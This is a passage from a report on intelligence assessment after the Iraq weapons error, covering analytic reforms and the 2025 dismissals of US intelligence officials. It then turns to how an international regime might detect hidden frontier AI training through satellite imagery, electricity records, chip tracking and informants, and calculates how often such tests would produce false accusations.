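A better check was available in principle. Iran belongs to the chemical weapons treaty, which allows any member to request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. No member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years, and an inspection would also need a location, which Katz would not give. Mehr News' *Iran world's biggest victim of chemical weapons* reports that Iran told the treaty's inspectorate that attacks during the war had damaged several declared facilities that inspectors used to visit, which would have made checking harder.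 Mehr is an Iranian news agency, so the claim needs verification.

### Harder to use force, or easier to ignore intelligence?

The Iraq error weakened later accusations most when a leader needed someone else's agreement. Bush wanted his agencies to confirm a Syrian weapons programme, Cameron wanted a majority in the Commons, and Obama chose to ask Congress for approval. Each had to persuade people who remembered 2003. The leaders who struck Syria in 2017 and 2018, and Iran in 2025 and 2026, did not make their decisions depend on a vote in the legislature.

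The error may even have made it easier to reject intelligence that weakened the case for an attack. In December 2016, when American agencies concluded that Russia had interfered in the presidential election, Trump's transition team replied that these were "the same people" who had said Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. A leader can use that argument against any assessment he dislikes, including one that finds no weapons programme. Trump might have overruled Gabbard in 2025 without the Iraq precedent, since he trusted his own judgement on many subjects, but the precedent made it easier.

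Intelligence still had some influence. The 2007 estimate seems to have constrained Bush, and the doubts about Iran's chemical weapons gave opponents of a new attack an argument they could use in public. At the end of November 2026, Trump told Ravid that he had not approved Israeli strikes and questioned how imminent the chemical threat was. But he said Israel should wait until it had a stable government, and did not ask for better evidence about the weapons.

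## Have the reforms after Iraq worked?

The reforms require analysts to be more open about their sources and doubts, but nobody has shown that the reforms make judgements about secret weapons programmes more accurate. They also did not stop several senior American intelligence officials from losing their jobs in 2025 after producing assessments that contradicted the president.

### What changed

Until 2005 the head of the CIA also led the American intelligence agencies as a group. George Tenet therefore ran one of the agencies in the dispute over the aluminium tubes while overseeing all of them. In 2004, responding to the September 2001 attacks as well as Iraq, Congress passed a law that gave the wider job to a new Director of National Intelligence. The new director's office (ODNI) says on its *IC Analytic Standards* page that the law also required it to put someone in charge of keeping analysis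 objective and independent of politics.

The office issued two sets of rules in 2007 and has since revised both. Directive 203 covers how analysts reason and write, and Directive 206 covers how they describe their sources. Britain made its own changes after Lord Butler's review. The table lists the main changes and the errors they address.

| What went wrong over Iraq | What changed |
|---|---|
| The October 2002 estimate credited "multiple sensitive sources" for a claim that came almost entirely from Curveball | Directive 206: analysts must cite the source behind each judgement and describe how credible it is |
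| Readers could not tell whether "moderate confidence" applied to the date of an Iraqi bomb or to the whole nuclear programme | Directive 203: analysts may not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence |
| The agencies went from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it had them | Directive 203: analysts must explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones |
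| No agency suggested that Iraq might have ended its programmes | Directive 203: analysts must assess plausible alternatives |
| The MI6 officers who checked reports worked in the teams that ran the sources | MI6 made a senior officer responsible for the quality of its reports |
| The British dossier left out the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings | Butler recommended a very senior chairman for the committee, "demonstrably beyond influence" |

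*Likelihood* means how probable analysts think something is, as distinct from their confidence in the evidence. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current text of Directive 203, gives each phrase about likelihood a numerical range, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 80 to 95 per cent for "very likely". Vague phrases had misled presidents before. In 1961 American military planners thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30 per cent chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good. Britain adopted a similar scale under a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis, a post the government created after Butler reported.

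The Chilcot report led mainly to advice on how to make decisions. In 2018 the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation*, a handbook that encourages staff to challenge plans and assumptions. It is guidance for officials, and ministers can ignore it.

### Gaps in the sourcing rules

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, would have shown readers how much the estimate depended on Curveball, but not that he was lying. Under the directive, analysts take their description of a secret source from the original report. Nobody had properly checked Curveball, so an analyst who followed the rule would have copied an unchecked description. The directive also "strongly encourages", but does not require, a summary of which sources really corroborate each other.

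Reports from known fabricators also stayed in circulation. *Case Study* argues that a uniform rule to recall or reissue such reports could have kept the defector Harith's claims out of the estimate and out of Colin Powell's speech. Directive 206 contains no such rule. The agencies may have separate classified procedures, but outsiders cannot check them. A citation leads the reader back to the original report, but this helps only if someone has attached a warning to it.

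The directive helps the public even less, because analysts must remove the sourcing information from any version for publication. In a crisis, they can send officials an assessment without full sourcing and supply the rest up to 30 days later. Congress authorised force against Iraq less than two weeks after the October estimate appeared, so sourcing delayed by 30 days would have arrived after the vote.

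### Do reviewers agree on what meets the standards?

ODNI uses Directive 203 to grade finished reports, but the grades are useful only if different reviewers give the same report similar ones. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested this with 15 people experienced in marking university essays. After two hours of training, each used ODNI's scoring guide to grade the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems.

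The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure for a single reviewer was 0.37, so only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the reports, and the rest came from differences between reviewers and from chance. Averaging three reviewers' scores raised the figure to 0.61, which counts as good, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. ODNI already uses several reviewers, so its grades may be fairly consistent.

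Consistent grades can still be wrong, because averaging cancels out reviewers' individual quirks but not an assumption they all share. In 2002 a panel who were all sure that Iraq had weapons might have agreed that the estimate covered enough alternatives. Some participants also complained that the scoring guide rewarded "box-ticking", because a report could earn marks for presenting evidence even if the evidence was weak. The study left out the standard that analysts should explain changes in their judgements, which might have done the most good in 2002, because the invented problems had no earlier assessments.

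### Does comparing hypotheses help?

The CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised the best-known method for considering alternatives, the "analysis of competing hypotheses". An analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop her from just collecting support for what she already believes.

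Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half received half a day's training in the method. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 pieces of evidence about the man, such as his language, and how common each trait was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46 per cent.

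| Result | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% of the 16 whose working was clear enough to judge |

Both groups did only slightly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The trial was too small to rule out a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction, so it does not prove that the method is useless. But the result for population shares is worrying, because these shares are base rates and the method has no step for using them.

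However, the trial gave analysts a complete list of possible answers, so it did not test whether the method would help them think of the right one. That might have helped most over Iraq, because in 2002 the agencies had failed to list the right answer. A method that forced someone to list "Iraq destroyed its weapons and cannot prove it" as a possible answer could have been valuable even if the scoring was poor.

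*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, a larger trial by Maegherman, Ask and colleagues with 191 law students, also found little benefit. The students read about a criminal suspect and chose which further questions to ask. Students taught the method and students taught only about bias both mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, and the two groups gave similar ratings of his guilt. Only about a third of those taught the method said they used the grid. Official handbooks had recommended the method for years by 2024, when Dhami, Belton and colleagues wrote in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that they knew of no earlier study testing whether the grid's layout helps.

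Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, think this is typical. They argue that intelligence agencies adopted methods without testing them, because respected insiders found them sensible, and that some of these methods may make analysis worse.

### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made between 2005 and 2011. Analysts had given each a numerical probability, such as a one in ten chance that a country would start a war within six months. Experts then determined what had happened.

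The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, but they were too cautious. They would have been better calibrated if, for example, the analysts had replaced 75 per cent with 90. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) later examined forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. The 2,013 forecasts that the researchers could convert into numbers were also accurate but too cautious.

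These results show that analysts can make good forecasts and express them clearly, but they don't show that the post-Iraq reforms caused this. The unit was Canadian, and the studies did not compare its work before and after any reform. In a published reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out that 96 per cent of the forecasts in the first study covered less than a year. The analysts also got more than half of the forecasts almost perfectly right, which suggests that many of the questions were easy.

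Judgements about whether a country has a hidden weapons programme are harder to score. Experts can usually tell within a year whether a war has started, but they may never learn whether an accused country had a secret laboratory. Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were unclear, and many accusations about hidden programmes would be left out for the same reason.

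Hidden programmes are also much rarer than the events in the Canadian study, which happened in roughly 40 or 60 per cent of cases (the published figures fit either). So even if analysts were right 94 per cent of the time, most of their accusations could be false, as with the drug tests on athletes.

### Better judgement or more caution?

After a famous false accusation, an agency can avoid another by demanding more evidence before it accuses anyone. Tetlock and Mellers call this the crudest form of learning, because the agency has not become better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

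Suppose an agency detects 90 per cent of real programmes and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of innocent countries. In a standard statistical model of detection, it could cut false accusations to 3 per cent just by requiring stronger evidence before making an accusation, but it would then detect only about 75 per cent of real programmes. Someone who counted only the false accusations would think the reforms had worked. To find out whether the agency's judgement had improved, an outsider would need to know how often it made each kind of error before and after the reforms.

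Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not systematically track how accurate their forecasts are, so there is little record of whether accuracy improved after the reforms. The successes after 2003, such as the careful judgements about Syria's reactor, fit the view that the reforms helped. But the agencies had better evidence about the reactor than they had about Iraq's weapons, so they might have got it right under the old rules.

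### The dismissals of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump used a wartime law from 1798 to deport Venezuelans whom his administration accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed that Venezuela's government, then led by Nicolás Maduro, was directing the gang. In April the National Intelligence Council, which produces NIEs, concluded that Maduro's government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed, and the council's memo recorded their view.

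The New York Times reported that an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had asked the council to rethink and rewrite its analysis. The council kept its main conclusion. In May, about a week after the memo became public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working with Trump to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Officials also accused Collins of political bias but published no evidence.

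The following month, a preliminary assessment leaked to the press in which the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. The agency had marked the assessment as low confidence, and the administration cited that label as a reason to dismiss it. In August Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, removed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials said Hegseth had lost confidence in him but did not explain why.

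The timing suggests that the assessments contributed to these dismissals. The evidence is stronger for Collins and Langan-Riekhof, because Gabbard's aide had already tried to change the memo. The link is less certain in Kruse's case, because on the same day Hegseth removed two other senior officers who had nothing to do with the Iran assessment.

Directive 203 forbids analysts to let policy preferences shape their judgements, and gives them an ombudsman to hear complaints about political interference. Analysts outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first. The ombudsman can advise, arbitrate, recommend changes or open an inquiry, but the directive gives him no power to reverse a dismissal. He reports to one of the director's deputies, so he would have had little leverage over Gabbard.

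The ombudsman can still expose interference after it happens. In January 2021, two months after the presidential election, Barry Zulauf, who then held the post, told Congress that political concerns had delayed or distorted analysis of foreign interference in the vote. He blamed officials for changes to reports on Russia, but also found that some analysts had held back their work on China because they disliked the administration's policies.

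Written standards probably helped the council's analysts defend their conclusion about Venezuela, since they could point to the evidence and to the FBI's recorded disagreement, but Collins still lost his job. Other analysts may now soften an unwelcome judgement before anyone asks them to, which outsiders would find very hard to detect. Unwelcome intelligence has still reached Congress since then, including in Gabbard's own testimony about Iran in March 2026. But in August 2025 she announced plans to cut more than 40 per cent of the staff in her office, which is responsible for checking whether agencies follow the standards.

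### What better reports cannot fix

The directives improve how analysts handle evidence but don't give them more of it. In 2002 the agencies had few reliable sources in Iraq. Under the current rules, they might have written that Iraq probably had some old chemical weapons, that their confidence was low, and that most of the evidence for mobile laboratories came from one man whom no American intelligence officer had been able to question. That would have been much more honest than the October estimate, but readers still would not have learned that the weapons were gone.

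The directives also do not bind the people who receive the reports. The White House did not ask for the October estimate, and no directive requires a president to ask for one before going to war, or to accept its conclusions.

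## What does hidden AI training look like from outside?

From outside, a site that secretly trained AI systems would look much like any other data centre, a building full of computers that uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. This is the main difficulty for an *exclusive regime*, an international arrangement under which only approved projects, or nobody, may develop frontier AI. Several research groups have drafted such arrangements, but none is in force.

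### What the regime would have to find

A state or firm could break the rules in three main ways. It could carry out a large training run without permission, keep undeclared AI chips, or do banned research into better training methods.

Training an AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so draft regimes limit the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, in a training run. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare four drafts whose bans start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. They expect that any limit will need to be lowered over time, because better methods let developers get the same results with fewer operations.

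Chips differ in speed, so researchers measure a site's capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, gives this formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

**H100-equivalents = peak operations per second / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)**

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half, 10²⁵ in two weeks and 10²⁷ in four years. A site with 1,000 would take ten times as long, but would still reach the strictest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about two weeks. The lower the limit, the smaller the sites the regime has to find.

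Banned research may need very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two well-known AI models with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large systems, so a project to advance frontier AI would need more chips and be easier to notice.

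The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for three sizes of site, assuming that nobody is trying to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Cooling visible from above | Innocent sites with similar cooling or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts (MW) | Rows of cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | Ordinary data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital campuses |
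| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of mid-sized commercial buildings |

### Cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so most large data centres have cooling equipment outside or on the roof. Epoch AI looks for this equipment in satellite pictures, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together these usually distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

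Cooling towers are more revealing on a small building than on a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American figures that 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could be in one of these smaller buildings, since it needs only about 2,000 square metres. The United States has almost six million commercial buildings, nearly all of them in the smaller group, so well over 100,000 small buildings have cooling towers. However, a data centre's tall arrays should stand out from small rooftop units.

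The claim that satellites can reliably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on one study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, software that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four is a very small sample, and software that recognised a third of small sites would still miss all four about one time in five. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest detectable size.

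The paper does not report the classifier's false-positive rate, meaning how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. Without that figure, its perfect score above 10 MW is little evidence of how useful it would be in a search, since software that flagged every building on Earth would also find every data centre. Even a classifier that never made this mistake would flag lawful data centres along with hidden ones, because it recognises only the type of building.

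Searching a whole country is also harder than sorting a set of pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports, company announcements and other databases, and says it may miss many sites below 100 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public efforts, but 10 MW looks optimistic as the smallest site a search could find without leads.

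A 10 MW site will also hold more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. At the 2028 ratio, 10 MW would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the number in the table.

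Analysts can misread the equipment too. Epoch AI first mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Analysts could also underestimate Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

### Electricity use

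Data centres draw power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company could therefore use its records to pick out a 10 MW data centre, but the same search would turn up smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States, some using up to 500 MW. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and warned that this was likely an undercount.

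Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite pictures and electricity records as independent evidence that would narrow the search if combined. Together they can rule out a smelter, which uses a lot of power but has no rows of chillers. But an ordinary data centre has both high power use and cooling equipment because of the same lawful computers, so its electricity records would add very little to a suspicious satellite picture.

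Cryptocurrency mines can also pass both tests. The satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image showing the cooling systems and substations of what it called one of the largest data centres in the United States. The site belonged to a bitcoin mining company. SatVu also plans to use thermal images to monitor steel and cement works, according to DataCentreNews UK.

### Chip purchases

AI chips are easier to track than data centres because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced chips, and three companies make the special memory they need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends following chips from the factory instead of hoping to detect secret data centres.

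This would work best for chips that factories have not yet made. For existing chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to the company that owned them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

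Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. An earlier Epoch AI dataset identified sites that held only 15 per cent of the chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show how fast coverage has grown.

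The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is much more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips under a joint agreement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. However, in *Additional research for Plan A*, the project describes "substantial uncertainty" about its model of covert projects and says many of its team members had different intuitions. Even if the estimate is right, about 300,000 of 20.2 million chips would remain untracked.

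Missing chips could be in a hidden training site, but they could also be spread among small firms and universities whose purchases nobody recorded. Treating them as evidence of a hidden site would repeat the mistake American analysts made when they took gaps in Iraq's chemical accounts as evidence of hidden weapons.

Secret purchases are ambiguous too. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so a foreign company that wanted them for an ordinary chatbot might lie about where the chips were going. Iraq's buyers had the same kind of reason to lie about tubes for rockets.

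*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests also checking the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. These records could reveal undeclared construction, but lawful data centres buy the same components.

### Staff movements

Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If several of them left their jobs at the same time and stopped appearing in public, an intelligence service might suspect a secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, two of which include monitoring where such researchers work.

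People also disappear from view when they join a new company, move to permitted research or leave the field, and a ban would make such moves far more common. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative, but even a much smaller fall would send thousands of researchers into new jobs at once, and any who joined a hidden project would be hard to identify.

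As with the workers at Iraq's planned magnet factory, investigators would need to know exactly what these people had worked on before and what the new job involved. This sign may also weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people.

### Informants

Someone who works at a site may know what its computers are doing, which no satellite can show. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues point out that a project spread across many sites would probably involve many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

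To encourage whistleblowers, Scher suggests financial rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. These offers could persuade people with real knowledge to take the serious risk of coming forward, but they would also attract fabricators like Curveball.

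An honest informant can also be wrong. A technician who saw thousands of chips and armed guards, and was forbidden to discuss the work, might conclude that the project was illegal. The same conditions could exist at an authorised military project or at a company protecting its trade secrets.

Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical presence. He cites Lord Butler's 2004 review as a guide to how agencies searched for those programmes. The review also describes how badly the same methods failed in Iraq.

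### Who is using the computers, and for what?

Satellite pictures are good for checking what a company has built. The Federation of American Scientists' study compares photographs of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its developer's announcements. The developer said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from 3 April showed that the foundations were still unfinished. The study suggests that the developer was optimistic or trying to make the project look ahead of schedule. Under an exclusive regime, a mismatch like this could look like an attempt to deceive inspectors.

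The study also describes a data centre in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. Local permits covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. Photographs could prove this breach because the permits limited the number of turbines, which are large and stood outdoors.

A limit on AI training applies to what happens inside a data centre, where satellites cannot see the chips or what they are calculating. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one that may be used to experiment on, train or run AI models, and the same site can do all three. For the Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI can estimate the power supply, the number of chips and the cost, but it lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Contracts between AI companies and the firms that rent them computers are often secret, so not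 knowing the user is normal and is not a sign of guilt.

Training a model and running one might draw power in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell them apart this way when a well-resourced state is trying to cheat, though temporary access to the code could help. That access would require the suspected state's cooperation.

### When someone is trying to hide

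Deliberate concealment weakens all of these signs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could confidently rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if an adversary were actively hiding it, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They describe this range as very uncertain because there is little public research on the problem.

This uncertainty can lead to the same reasoning that misled analysts over Iraq. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, suggests that a Chinese military command complex might hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government committed to such a programme "would seek to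 conceal any evidence". The possibility of concealment is a fair reason not to treat the lack of evidence as proof of innocence, but it does not make the suspicion more likely to be true.

### Why uranium is better evidence

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes find physical traces of the banned activity itself. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a particle with a much larger share has almost certainly been enriched. Traces can also survive a clean-up, as they did at al-Kibar in Syria.

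A particle of enriched uranium narrows the possible explanations to a few, which the aluminium tubes never did. It may not show whether anyone wanted a bomb, because most nuclear power stations also use enriched uranium.

Permitted and prohibited computation can run on the same chips, in the same building, with the same power supply and cooling. A company could answer customers' questions one month and train a banned model the next without changing anything a satellite could see. Training leaves no traces in the soil. It produces computer files, such as the trained model and the researchers' notes, which inspectors could not normally examine without access to the site or its computers. Almost all the evidence of hidden AI training visible from outside would therefore be dual-use, like Iraq's aluminium tubes.

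The regime could require governments to declare every site with more than a certain number of AI chips. An undeclared site would then be a violation whatever its computers were doing, so inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had trained a banned model there. They would still have to show that the building contained AI chips and not bitcoin-mining machines, and they would probably have to go inside to do that.

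## How many accusations of hidden AI training would be false?

If hidden training sites are rare, most of the sites that a single test flags will be innocent, even if the test is fairly accurate. Further tests can correct this only if they do not all wrongly flag the same innocent sites. No exclusive regime exists yet, so nobody knows how often its tests would be wrong or how many states would cheat, and any calculation has to start from assumptions.

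### A thousand sites

Suppose that two of 1,000 candidate sites are secretly training frontier AI, and that a satellite test flags 90 per cent of guilty sites and 5 per cent of innocent ones. On average, the test will flag 1.8 guilty sites and about 50 innocent ones, so a flagged site has about a 3.5 per cent chance of being guilty.

Investigators next check the flagged sites' electricity records and then their purchases. The table assumes that both tests are as accurate as the satellite test and that the three tests' errors are independent.

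| Tests that flag the site | Guilty sites remaining | Innocent sites remaining | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | 998 | 0.2% |
| Satellite | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Satellite and electricity | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% |
| Satellite, electricity and purchases | 1.5 | 0.1 | 92% |

An accusation would usually be right if all three tests had flagged the site. But requiring all three would miss about 27 per cent of guilty sites, because each test misses a tenth of the guilty sites that reach it.

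The false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. If the satellite test caught every guilty site instead of 90 per cent, the probability that a site flagged once is guilty would rise only from 3.5 to 3.9 per cent. If the test instead flagged 1 per cent of innocent sites rather than 5, that probability would rise from 3.5 to 15 per cent. The missing false-positive rate for Clymer's satellite classifier is therefore an important gap.

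A false-positive rate of 5 per cent is also optimistic for satellites, because their images cannot distinguish lawful data centres from hidden ones. If all 1,000 candidates are data centres and the test flags 90 per cent of both kinds, the probability that a flagged site is guilty is still 0.2 per cent. Investigators would first have to exclude the lawful sites, for example by using a register of declared data centres.

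Without a complete register of data centres, a site's obscurity would not be grounds for suspicion. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are so obscure that Epoch's researchers will find no news, rumours or database entries about them.

### Tests that fail together

Suppose that half of the 50 innocent sites the satellite test flags are bitcoin mines and ordinary data centres, which the electricity test will flag for the same reason. Both tests would then flag about 26 innocent sites and 1.6 guilty ones, so a site flagged by both would have about a 6 per cent chance of being guilty, instead of 39 per cent.

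If the purchase test makes the same mistake, it does not help. The same 25 innocent sites will fail every test of this kind, however many investigators add. Even if both guilty sites also failed every test, only two of the 27 failing sites, or about 7 per cent, would be guilty.

A much smaller overlap also adds many false accusations. The next table varies the share of falsely flagged sites that fail every test for the same reason.

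| Share of false flags with a common cause | After one test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 35% | 70% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 18% | 22% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 6% | 6% |

In the 10 per cent row, five misleading sites out of 1,000 lower the final probability from 92 to 22 per cent.

Satellite, electricity and purchase evidence are likely to raise false alarms about the same sites, because a lawful data centre produces all three signs. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite and electricity evidence independent because a site disguised as an ordinary building may still use a suspicious amount of power, and one with normal-looking power use may still look odd from above. That is a good reason to think the two tests will not both miss the same hidden training site. It does not apply to false alarms, because a lawful data centre has no reason to hide either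 sign.

Analysts can also count one observation twice. Epoch AI discloses that it bases its estimates of the power and computing capacity of Google's Omaha site partly on satellite pictures and on a model that estimates power from cooling equipment. But an intelligence officer who received the picture from one office and the power estimate from another might mistake them for two separate pieces of evidence, although both came from the same chillers.

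Purchase records can mislead analysts in a similar way. Suppose 10,000 chips are missing and an analyst finds a building that could hold that many. If she worked out its capacity from its cooling equipment, the match adds little to the satellite evidence, since many lawful buildings of that size would match too.

Proposals for catching cheats tend to emphasise the number of methods available. MIRI is a research institute that advocates an international halt to frontier AI. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several methods together make it "highly unlikely" that a training run split between many places would stay secret. That may be right, but catching the most cheats requires investigating every site that fails even one test. If ten independent tests each flagged 5 per cent of innocent sites, about 40 per cent of innocent sites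 would be investigated.

Requiring several tests to agree has the opposite effect, clearing more innocent sites but missing more guilty ones. An agency could reasonably use the loose rule to choose which sites to look at and the strict rule to decide which to accuse. But it would be wrong to claim both the loose rule's detection rate and the strict rule's reliability for the same accusation.

An additional test is most useful when it goes wrong for different reasons from the earlier ones. A technician may lie to get a reward, for example, but her lie does not depend on whether the building has chillers. Her account can distinguish a data centre running hidden training from a lawful one that looks identical if it includes details of the training run that investigators know she could not have learned elsewhere. If she describes only the building, she may be repeating what anyone could see in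 a satellite picture.

### When the threshold falls

The regime would have to search more sites each time it lowered its limit on computing power. Pilz and Heim estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres exceed 10 megawatts, but this is a 70 per cent confidence interval, so the true number could well lie outside it. They estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100-equivalents. As a rough check, a commercial database available at Princeton University lists more than 13,000 data centres worldwide, including cryptocurrency sites, according to Bordelon's guide for the university's library.

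The table keeps the two guilty sites and the three independent tests, and changes only the number of candidates.

| Candidate sites | Innocent sites that one test flags | Probability of guilt after one test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | 17 | 10% | 66% | 97% |
| 1,325 | 66 | 2.6% | 33% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.4% | 6% | 54% |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 0.1% | 2% | 28% |

Evidence that would justify considerable confidence about a large site is therefore close to a coin toss, or worse, for a small one.

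There might be more than two guilty sites at the lower limit, since more people could afford to break the rules. If the number rose in proportion, to 20 out of 10,000, a single flag would again mean a 3.5 per cent probability of guilt, but investigators would still have about 500 innocent sites to clear. The tests would also be less accurate, because small data centres look more like other buildings. If there were two guilty sites among 10,000, and the satellite test caught only 30 per cent of guilty sites while still flagging 5 per cent of innocent ones, the probability of guilt after one flag would be about 0.1 per cent.

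Focusing on large sites might not avoid this. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat could connect several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each for one large training run, so inspectors may need to monitor relatively small data centres.

These figures count only data centres. A search that began with satellite pictures of every building would have far more innocent candidates. Flagging 5 per cent of the almost six million commercial buildings in the United States would produce about 300,000 suspects. To keep false flags to 50, the software could wrongly flag only one in every 120,000 buildings.

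Even searches for solar farms, which look distinctive from above and whose owners rarely try to hide them, have needed a lot of checking. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which maps commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines worldwide, used a separate model to filter out false positives and notes that such filtering takes "non-trivial labor investments".

### Do analysts start with suspects?

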